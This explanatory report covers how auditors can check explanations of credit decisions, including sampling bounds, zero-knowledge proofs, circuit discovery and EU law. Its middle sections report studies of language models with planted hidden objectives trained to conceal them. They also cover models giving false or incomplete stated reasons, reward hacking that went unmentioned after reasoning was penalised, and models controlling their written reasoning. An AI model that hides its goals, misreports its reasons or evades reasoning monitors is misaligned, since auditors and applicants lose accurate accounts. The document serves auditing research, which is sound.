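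The lender can't always solve the problem by choosing larger regions, because a simple rule may be accurate only in a small one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any explanation of a point on the outer sphere that consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region holds at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion.

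Explanations are easier to check for credit data than for images. Anchors, which give a range for each input, are designed to cover as many cases as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check them when a table has few columns. The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation has no clear region or local rule, so the bounds don't show how hard SHAP explanations are to audit. An auditor who has only the decisions and the SHAP values has no rule to compare with other applicants' decisions.

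### Letting the auditor choose the applications

An auditor who can query the model can create applications that fall within the region an explanation covers. For the explanation with 20 inputs, the auditor can draw each input from the half that the region covers, submit the application and compare the decision with the rule. As in the direct tests described earlier, 299 applications without a mismatch support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the local loss is below 1%. A random sample would need about 314 million applicants to provide as many cases from the region.

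The auditor can check a local explanation only if the lender states the region it covers. An explanation from LIME is usually just a list of weights, so the auditor also needs the kernel width and the way LIME altered the case. The made-up applications used in the check should resemble real applicants, since the local loss is a share of real people. Making realistic applications is easy when the inputs are independent, but otherwise the auditor needs data on how the inputs vary together.

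Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for an audit of discrimination or the use of postcodes, but not for an audit of whether applicants receive accurate reasons, because the auditor then has to examine the explanations.

When queries are limited, the auditor's choice of what to test also matters. If the auditor tests only the inputs named in an explanation, the lender benefits from leaving out the postcode. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this incentive in five language models that reported which factors influenced their answers, using four benchmarks. Making a small share of the checks independent of the report removed the incentive to leave factors out, without increasing the total number of checks. An auditor of the lender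 could similarly set aside some queries for inputs chosen before reading any explanations.

### Running the explanation method independently

The auditor can also recompute the explanations. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, this takes hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation. If the lender has disclosed the baseline, settings and seed, the auditor should get the same numbers, apart from small computing differences. A larger discrepancy means the lender did not do what it reported. If the lender has not disclosed these details, a discrepancy may mean only that the auditor chose different ones.

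When the lender won't share its model or the applicants' data, the lender and the auditor may be able to run the method on encrypted inputs. *XorSHAP* is a version of SHAP for decision-tree models that aims to preserve privacy this way. SHAP is already slow on ordinary data, and encryption makes it slower.

A successful rerun shows that the lender did the calculation correctly, but not that the lender's baseline suited the audit question or that the auditor queried the model that refused the applicant.

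### Full access to the model

An auditor who has the model, source code and training data can check how the lender implemented the explanation method and whether it chose sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues accept that this would stop the lender from manipulating the explanations. They still advise the auditor to test the model directly, because the files do not show which of several defensible explanations is correct. A full examination, including retraining, could also take more staff and computing than an auditor has.

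*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which deals partly with the reasons lenders give for refusing consumer credit, found that established criteria can give different answers about whether the same explanation is faithful. The criteria differ in the claim attributed to the explanation, the comparisons used to test that claim and the way the results are combined. Even an auditor with full access has to settle these points.

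Even complete knowledge of a model may not be enough to calculate the local loss. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate a model's average decision in the neighbourhood of each case, which covers explanations whose rule is a single decision, such as anchors. They proved that this can be impossible from a sample of any fixed size even when the model is fully known, because the averages also depend on how the population is distributed. This happens when too many separate neighbourhoods contain both decisions. The auditor therefore needs data about applicants as well as the model.

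### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Many lenders would refuse to hand over their models. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed a way for a lender to prove that it calculated a LIME explanation correctly while keeping the model's weights secret. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights, but that the lender cannot later match to different ones. The lender also commits to a secret random number.
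2. The applicant submits an application along with another random number. The two numbers together determine the altered copies of the application that LIME uses, so the lender can't select convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that someone performed a calculation correctly on secret data. The proof covers the model's output for every altered copy, the weight each copy received and the linear model fitted to the results.
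4. The applicant or the auditor checks the proof by computer.

Checking that a linear model fits well is easier than finding one that does. So the lender fits the model in the ordinary way and proves only that the result is within a small margin of the best possible fit.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested the system on the Adult, Credit and German Credit datasets, which have 14 to 23 inputs, with 300 altered copies for each explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This avoids the problem, described earlier, of LIME finding nothing to explain because the model refuses every copy. For neural networks, the costs per explanation were:

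| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 refusals would take almost 20 hours on the experiment's 64-processor server. The researchers had not tried to run the work in parallel, however. Checking all 1,000 proofs would take less than two minutes.

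The models were small. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, or fewer than 1,000 parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but its measure of fairness does not require proving the model's output for individual cases. A proof of a LIME explanation has to cover hundreds of such outputs.

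A valid proof means that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The explanation still has LIME's usual weaknesses, and the lender may have chosen the width to suit itself before making the commitment. ExpProof allows the settings to be public or secret, and an auditor should insist on public ones. The system also works only with LIME. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves calculations based on Shapley values, but these measure the value of each training record, not the influence of each input on a decision.

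Yadav, Laufer and colleagues also point out that their proof does not cover how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that builds models from many decision trees. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) reports proofs of training for linear and logistic regression on credit card default data. Each training step took up to about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and added up to 80 KB to the proof. At those rates, a run of 1,000 steps would take 50 minutes to prove and produce an 80 MB proof. Such a proof ties the model to a specific dataset and training procedure, but someone still has to judge whether the data and procedure were suitable.

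Auditors need independent test data even when a company supplies a cryptographic proof of its model's performance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a proof can be valid for test data the company already knew, yet the committed model may not perform the same way on new cases.

Secure hardware offers another way to keep the model confidential. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the auditor's code and test data against the company's model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that signs a record of the software it started with. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the record with an approved version. They still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the result can't be more reliable than the auditor's code.

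### Matching the audited model to the one in use

A lender could show the auditor one model and use another to decide on loans. With ExpProof, the lender commits cryptographically to a model and supplies a proof with the decision and its explanation. An applicant who checks the proof knows that the committed model produced both. But this covers only decisions that come with a proof, and it can't show whether an employee later overrode the model.

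A simpler check is to resubmit old applications to the audited model. As before, if none of 299 randomly chosen applications gets a different decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below 1%. The auditor should get the original decisions from the applicants, or from records the lender couldn't have changed.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes such a record for audits of approval rates. The lender first commits to a model and proves that the model treats two groups similarly on a set of data. Whenever a customer applies, their computer sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the application and the decision, without revealing either. Later the auditor selects ν decisions at random from each group. The lender must then prove, for each one, that the record matches the fingerprint and that the committed model gives the same decision.

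Suppose the lender's cheating changes the measured gap between the groups' approval rates by ε. The probability of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

A lender that shifted the gap by one percentage point would have at most about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected with 3,800 checks in each group. For a shift of a quarter of a point, that limit is 0.9%. One passage in the paper gives the 5 in a billion figure for 1,000 checks per group, but by the paper's formula, 1,000 checks would leave a 0.7% chance of missing a one-point shift.

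In the experiments, which used logistic regression on a laptop, answering a customer query took 0.22 to 0.25 seconds, and an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds of audit time per customer query.

OATH assumes that the customers are real, that they enter their details truthfully, and that none of the parties collude. It also compares only decisions, and two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. An explanation of the committed model could therefore be wrong about the model that refused the applicant.

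An honest lender may also have good reasons to change its model, for example by retraining it every quarter. *CertClaim* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI coding services, whose customers want to know which model is answering. It found that existing tests either flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the one the provider claims to use. It proposes listing the authorised configurations in the claim itself, then testing whether any single one explains all the evidence. A lender could commit to each new version in the same way and record which version made each decision.

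A lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to prove which version answered. Secure hardware can provide this evidence by signing each output, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found little of this protection on the market. Google sells secure computing environments but does not offer it when customers query its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud service. The paper found no documentation of such a service from Anthropic or OpenAI.

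## Model internals and stated reasoning as audit evidence

The methods described so far suit a model that reads a few inputs and returns a score. Suppose the lender replaces its points formula with a language model that reads the application as text, writes several paragraphs about it and ends with "approve" or "refuse". The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so when it writes its decision, its input includes everything it has already written about the applicant.

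SHAP or Integrated Gradients can still divide the probability of the word "refuse" among the tokens before it. But much of the credit may go to a sentence the model has just written, such as "these debts are too high for this income". To explain that sentence, an analyst would have to explain each of its tokens, which also depend on earlier tokens. Language models also usually choose tokens partly at random, so a second run on the same application can produce different reasoning and even a different decision. The analyst could instead treat the whole process as one function, from the application to the share of runs that end in refusal. That requires many runs for every altered application, and it still doesn't show what happened between the application and the decision.

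To look for evidence about the steps between a model's input and its answer, auditors can examine the model's internals (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and the reasoning it writes before the answer.

### Circuit discovery

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation said to produce a particular behaviour. To look for one, analysts treat the network as a set of components joined by connections, or edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 156 main components. Of these, 144 are attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 are blocks that process the information at each word. There are 32,491 edges between them. Circuit discovery usually goes like this:

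1. Choose a behaviour with a checkable answer. A standard example is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification.
2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt, for example with other names, that no longer leads to that answer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the edge matters.
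4. Do the same for every edge. Testing thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so many tools estimate all the effects at once from gradients.
5. Keep the edges with effects above a threshold, disable the rest, and measure how well the remaining circuit still produces the answer.

The analyst must choose settings at every step, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much those choices affect the result. This study is separate from Hwang and colleagues' similarly titled work on SHAP.

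### One behaviour, thousands of defensible settings

Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including how to replace signals, which metric to use for judging a circuit and what threshold to set for keeping an edge. Every option came from a published implementation. One option crashed in the software library's own code, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no edge passed the threshold, so there was no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

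A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a company might file in the technical documentation that EU law requires. Each claim describes which layers of the model contribute most (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run.

The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

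F = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [ N (N − 1) ]

Here N is the number of specifications that gave a claim, n_c is the number that gave claim c, and the sum runs over the claims. The flip rate was 73.2%. Nine claims appeared, and if they had been equally common the rate would have been about 89%. The most common claim, given by 41.1% of the specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and early layers contribute most. The second, given by 28.5%, was that the circuit is sparse and late layers contribute most. A company could defend either claim about the same model on the same task.

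Fixing one of the choices for everybody would not solve the problem:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of claims that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Way of replacing signals | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The circuits do not appear to be different descriptions of a single mechanism. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Mahale found that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. The median pair also shared only 4% of their combined edges.

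Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which depends on the threshold and the other settings. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate falls to 27.5%. The rate for randomly drawn circuits of equal size is 42.3%, so circuit discovery picks up something real about the model. But both figures are averages over very different sizes. At 5,000 edges and above, all circuits, discovered or random, lead to the same claim. Below that, 34% to 58% of pairs of discovered circuits lead to different claims, depending on size. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones from 10 to 200 edges. They are less stable from 500 to 2,000 edges, where a random circuit touches nearly every component and so nearly always leads to the same claim.

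The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the specifications that gave a claim, although it made up 25% of the original grid. The flip rate is also calculated as if analysts were equally likely to choose any specification, but experienced analysts may favour a few and so agree more often. This is less reassuring if the analyst works for the audited company, because the company could pick the settings that produce the claim it prefers and cite a publication for each setting.

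Even a perfectly stable claim of this kind would help little in the loan case, because an auditor who knows that late layers contribute most to the model's output still does not know whether the postcode led to the refusal.

### Mahale's criterion for evidence fit to file

Mahale proposes a test of whether a claim based on a circuit is stable enough to file. Let π\* be the share of specifications that give the most common claim. The evidence is "filable" at tolerance α if

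π\* ≥ 1 − α

A tolerance of 20% requires at least 80% of the specifications to give the same claim. The GPT-2 result, at 41.1%, fails at all three tolerances Mahale considered (5%, 10% and 20%). A much simpler claim, written for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed.

To apply the criterion, the company lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It then runs all the specifications and reports the shares and how many specifications gave no circuit. The procedure is much easier to adopt because the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct.

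A pass at a 20% tolerance would still leave a good deal of disagreement. If exactly 80% of the specifications give one claim and the other 20% all give a second one, two specifications drawn at random differ 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 32% of the time. If the other 20% all give different claims, they differ 36% of the time. With a 5% tolerance, they differ just under 10% of the time in either case.

The company also draws up the list, so it can improve its score by leaving out settings that give awkward results. It can also raise the score by making the claim vaguer, since a program with only one possible output always scores 100%. The formula measures the share of the most common claim but doesn't require the company to file that claim, so an auditor should check that the two match. All the specifications could also agree and be wrong, so passing the test is a reason to take a claim seriously, but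 someone still has to check it against the model's behaviour. With those precautions, the criterion could be useful beyond circuits. For instance, the lender could list the defensible baselines for SHAP and report how often postcode is the leading reason.

### Exercises with planted flaws

Mahale's study is about whether analysts would agree about a circuit, but analysts who disagree might still find a serious fault in the model. In auditing exercises, researchers train a flaw into a model, then test whether auditors who do not know about it can find it.

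In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model's flaw was a hidden objective to exploit the way its training was scored, which the researchers had trained it to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the exercises in which tools for reading a model's internals clearly helped.

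Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run was a success if any was right.

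With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. They used another AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, such as openings for the target to continue, and reached success rates of 52% to 58%. The value of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone.
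- On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools reduced the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Some of the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of regulators, so the agent started asking about AI policy. But with two of the prompt-writing tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

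Internal tools can also mislead. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

An experiment in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a particular internal feature causes a behaviour. Three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, had been planted in each of two models. Some internal features were 5 to 22 times as active on prompts that brought out the objective as on other prompts. When the researchers suppressed these features, the measured rate of the behaviour fell from 1 to 0. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so the behaviour depended on their activity while the model wrote its answer. The test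 used prompts already known to bring out the objective, so it shows more about how an auditor could confirm a suspected flaw than about how to find an unknown one.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report the exercise most similar to a lending audit. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models had also learned to state their real rule, some to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and some to give no reason. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

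When the models stated their real rules, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the stated rules were false or missing, gradient-based attribution methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Attribution had an advantage here because these models give their decision first, so it could not attribute the decision to text the model had already written.

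Results from planted flaws also depend on how the researchers plant them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied the logit lens, a tool that translates activity partway through a model into the words it points towards, to 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The tool worked best on models that had kept their general abilities during training, and its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical models with planted demographic biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. A tool that fails on a model that lost general abilities in training might therefore do better on one that kept them.

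### Flaws that nobody planted

Planting a flaw can also make an auditor's job too easy. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour that no one had intended language models to learn. In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of values that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. The error came from the names of the code's parameters. After an AI agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

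The researchers collected many such experiments and used them to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. A second AI model had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. This held for both models they examined and for predictors from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted flaws are easier because they tend to appear as something out of place, such as a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. One tool's output stated the link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

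Likewise, in the loan example, a model that reads an application probably has some internal activity relating to the postcode whether or not the postcode affects the decision, so an auditor learns little from finding it. To show that the postcode mattered, the auditor has to change something in the application or inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their tools do this, because that would have meant running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also did not test circuit methods, and they leave open whether those methods or better versions of the same tools would succeed.

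### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read it without special tools, but it may not be a rationale in ISO/IEC's sense, an account of what caused the decision. The same model generates this text, and it can leave out a cause or give a reason that made no difference. The models that Zhong and colleagues trained on false rules decided correctly more than 95% of the time but confidently gave reasons unrelated to their decisions.

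A common way to measure omissions is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning ought to mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model, and separates the "thinking" that the model writes first from the answer it then gives:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
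|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The final answers left out the hint in 67% of cases, while the thinking text left it out in only 12%. An auditor should therefore ask for the full thinking text, since a lender that provides only the final answers withholds most of the useful evidence. Mentions were detected by keyword, though, and a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason.

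The rate of omission varies with the model and the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between model families. In every family, the stated reasoning was less likely to mention a hint based on social pressure than one that involved breaking a rule. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, using signs such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

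In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one detail. They looked for details that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. One was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the two decisions in a pair differed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the model's stated reason for refusing the first applicant was a high ratio of debt to income, and its stated reason for approving the second was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The lender's letter in the running example has the same fault, since it gives debt as the reason and omits the postcode.

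The stated reasoning may still have been true in some of the remaining 87.6% of responses. A language model can give different decisions on nearly identical applications for no clear reason, and religion may have played no part in those cases. Arcuschin and colleagues established the effect by showing that significantly more pairs changed in favour of minority religions than against them. That is good evidence about the model in general, but it does not identify the individual decisions that religion changed.

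The models often cited the details that the researchers tested. Across the loan, hiring and university admission tasks, 83% of the model-detail pairs that did not count as hidden biases were excluded because the model's reasoning mentioned the detail too often.

Asking a model about its own decision afterwards may add little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. For each model, the other's predictions were as good as its own, so the experiment gave no sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

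### Training that penalises the reasoning

A company can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google did not release any model from this run.

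According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

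*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes these figures, adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not exist yet.

A lender could make the same mistake if it penalised its model for mentioning postcodes in its reasoning. The model would probably mention them less often, but an auditor could not tell from the reasoning whether it had stopped using postcodes or only stopped writing about them. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should therefore ask whether training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning, and should test how postcodes affect the model's decisions whatever the answer.

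### Leads and certified reasons

An auditor can use a model's internals or written reasoning to decide what to test, or as proof of why the model made a decision. Many more errors are acceptable when deciding what to test, because a false lead only wastes some of the auditor's time. An auditor who certifies a wrong explanation gives an applicant or a regulator false information.

The religion result shows that stated reasoning is much more useful for finding a factor across many responses than for ruling it out in one. Suppose the auditor reads 20 responses in which religion changed the decision, and each independently has a 12.4% chance of citing it. The chance that at least one cites religion is 1 − 0.876²⁰, or about 93%. But if the auditor has to certify that religion did not affect one particular refusal, the absence of any mention is almost no evidence, because the reasoning would omit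 religion 87.6% of the time even if it had been decisive. Penalising the reasoning could remove even the rare mentions, and the auditor would lose those leads too.

AuditBench counts a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one as a success. This is reasonable when an auditor is looking for leads and can test all ten, but an auditor who had to certify a single reason could not claim the same success rate.

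Karvonen and colleagues doubt that internal tools have shown much value even for finding leads. They reviewed four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found that an AI model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and it is easier to call a cause obvious once it is known. However, the finding agrees with the AuditBench results, where the best tools only generated more prompts.

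To certify a reason, the auditor needs a direct test like those described earlier. But if a language model samples its words at random, one changed decision does not prove that the postcode matters, because the decision might have changed anyway. The auditor has to submit each version of the input many times and compare the rates, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses each. A fall in refusals from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30 is conclusive, but a fall from 26 to 20 is not, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Such testing is affordable, since a complete investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2.

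Some causes are hard to test by changing the input, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt is difficult, and the model's stated reasoning may not mention the test. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used tools that examine model internals on questions like this in its published model reports, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results. Nobody can check a tool's answer here, so an auditor has to judge the tool by its record on questions where the answer is known.

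## What the law requires an explanation to show

An auditor needs a criterion to judge whether the lender's letter was good enough, and it often comes from a law. Some laws give the refused applicant a right to know what caused the decision. Others require the lender to keep documents about its model, or to compare how often different groups succeed. We can use the loan as a test case for both EU and US law by imagining the lender operating in each place.

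A formula as simple as the lender's might fall outside some of these rules if staff had picked its points by judgement. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and guidance from US bank regulators excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. This example therefore assumes that the lender used machine learning to estimate the points from its past loans.

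### The procedure "actually applied"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits when a company can make a fully automated decision that significantly affects a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the company relies on the person's consent or on the needs of a contract, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also requires the company to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request.

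Lawyers long disagreed about whether EU law required an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

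An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for them to understand which data it used, even if the system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

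The words "actually applied" make this a duty to give a rationale in ISO/IEC's sense, and the lender's letter does not meet that duty because the model contains no 35% ceiling. A true explanation could still leave out the postcode deduction. Suppose the lender writes that it used the applicant's income, debts and postcode, and would have approved the application at an income of £37,000. Both statements are true, but the applicant cannot tell from them that the postcode lowered the score by 15 points. A court should probably reject this letter, because the Court of Justice described the main purpose of the right as enabling people to contest decisions, and an applicant cannot contest the list of districts without knowing that it lowered the score.

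The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice answered this question together with others, and its answer included no such requirement. The applicant therefore has a right to be told the procedure actually used, but no guaranteed way to verify the lender's account. National data protection authorities are better placed to check it, because the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need from the company, which could include the model's decisions on changed applications.

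The duty to explain still applies when a company buys a score from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The agency that calculates such a score therefore has to explain it.

### Trade secrets

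Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling the customer any more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide in advance that secrecy will generally prevail. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

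If the lender claimed that its list of districts was a trade secret, it would have to show the list to the authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The authority might then allow the lender to tell the applicant only that their own district is on the list, which would be enough for the applicant to challenge the deduction. However, the ruling gives no such access to a private auditor working for a consumer group, who would still depend on the lender's cooperation or on letters that customers had shared.

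### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current wording of the right to an explanation. The right belongs to anyone affected by a deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies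 only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated processing, so the Article 86 right is most useful when an employee makes the final decision after seeing the model's score.

The lender's letter does not mention the model, so it cannot explain the model's role. A revised letter might say that the model recommended refusal and that an employee agreed because the debts were above the ceiling. That account could be true even though the model has no ceiling. To check, the auditor should look at applications for which the ceiling and the score lead to different decisions. If employees regularly approved people with debts at 40% of income whenever the score was above 60, the ceiling was probably not their reason for this refusal.

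Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied", so a lender could argue that a reasonable account of the main elements is enough. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, takes the opposite view, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC's reading is better, because a person given a false reason would challenge something that did not affect the outcome.

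### When the AI Act's duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. An Austrian government consumer manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86.

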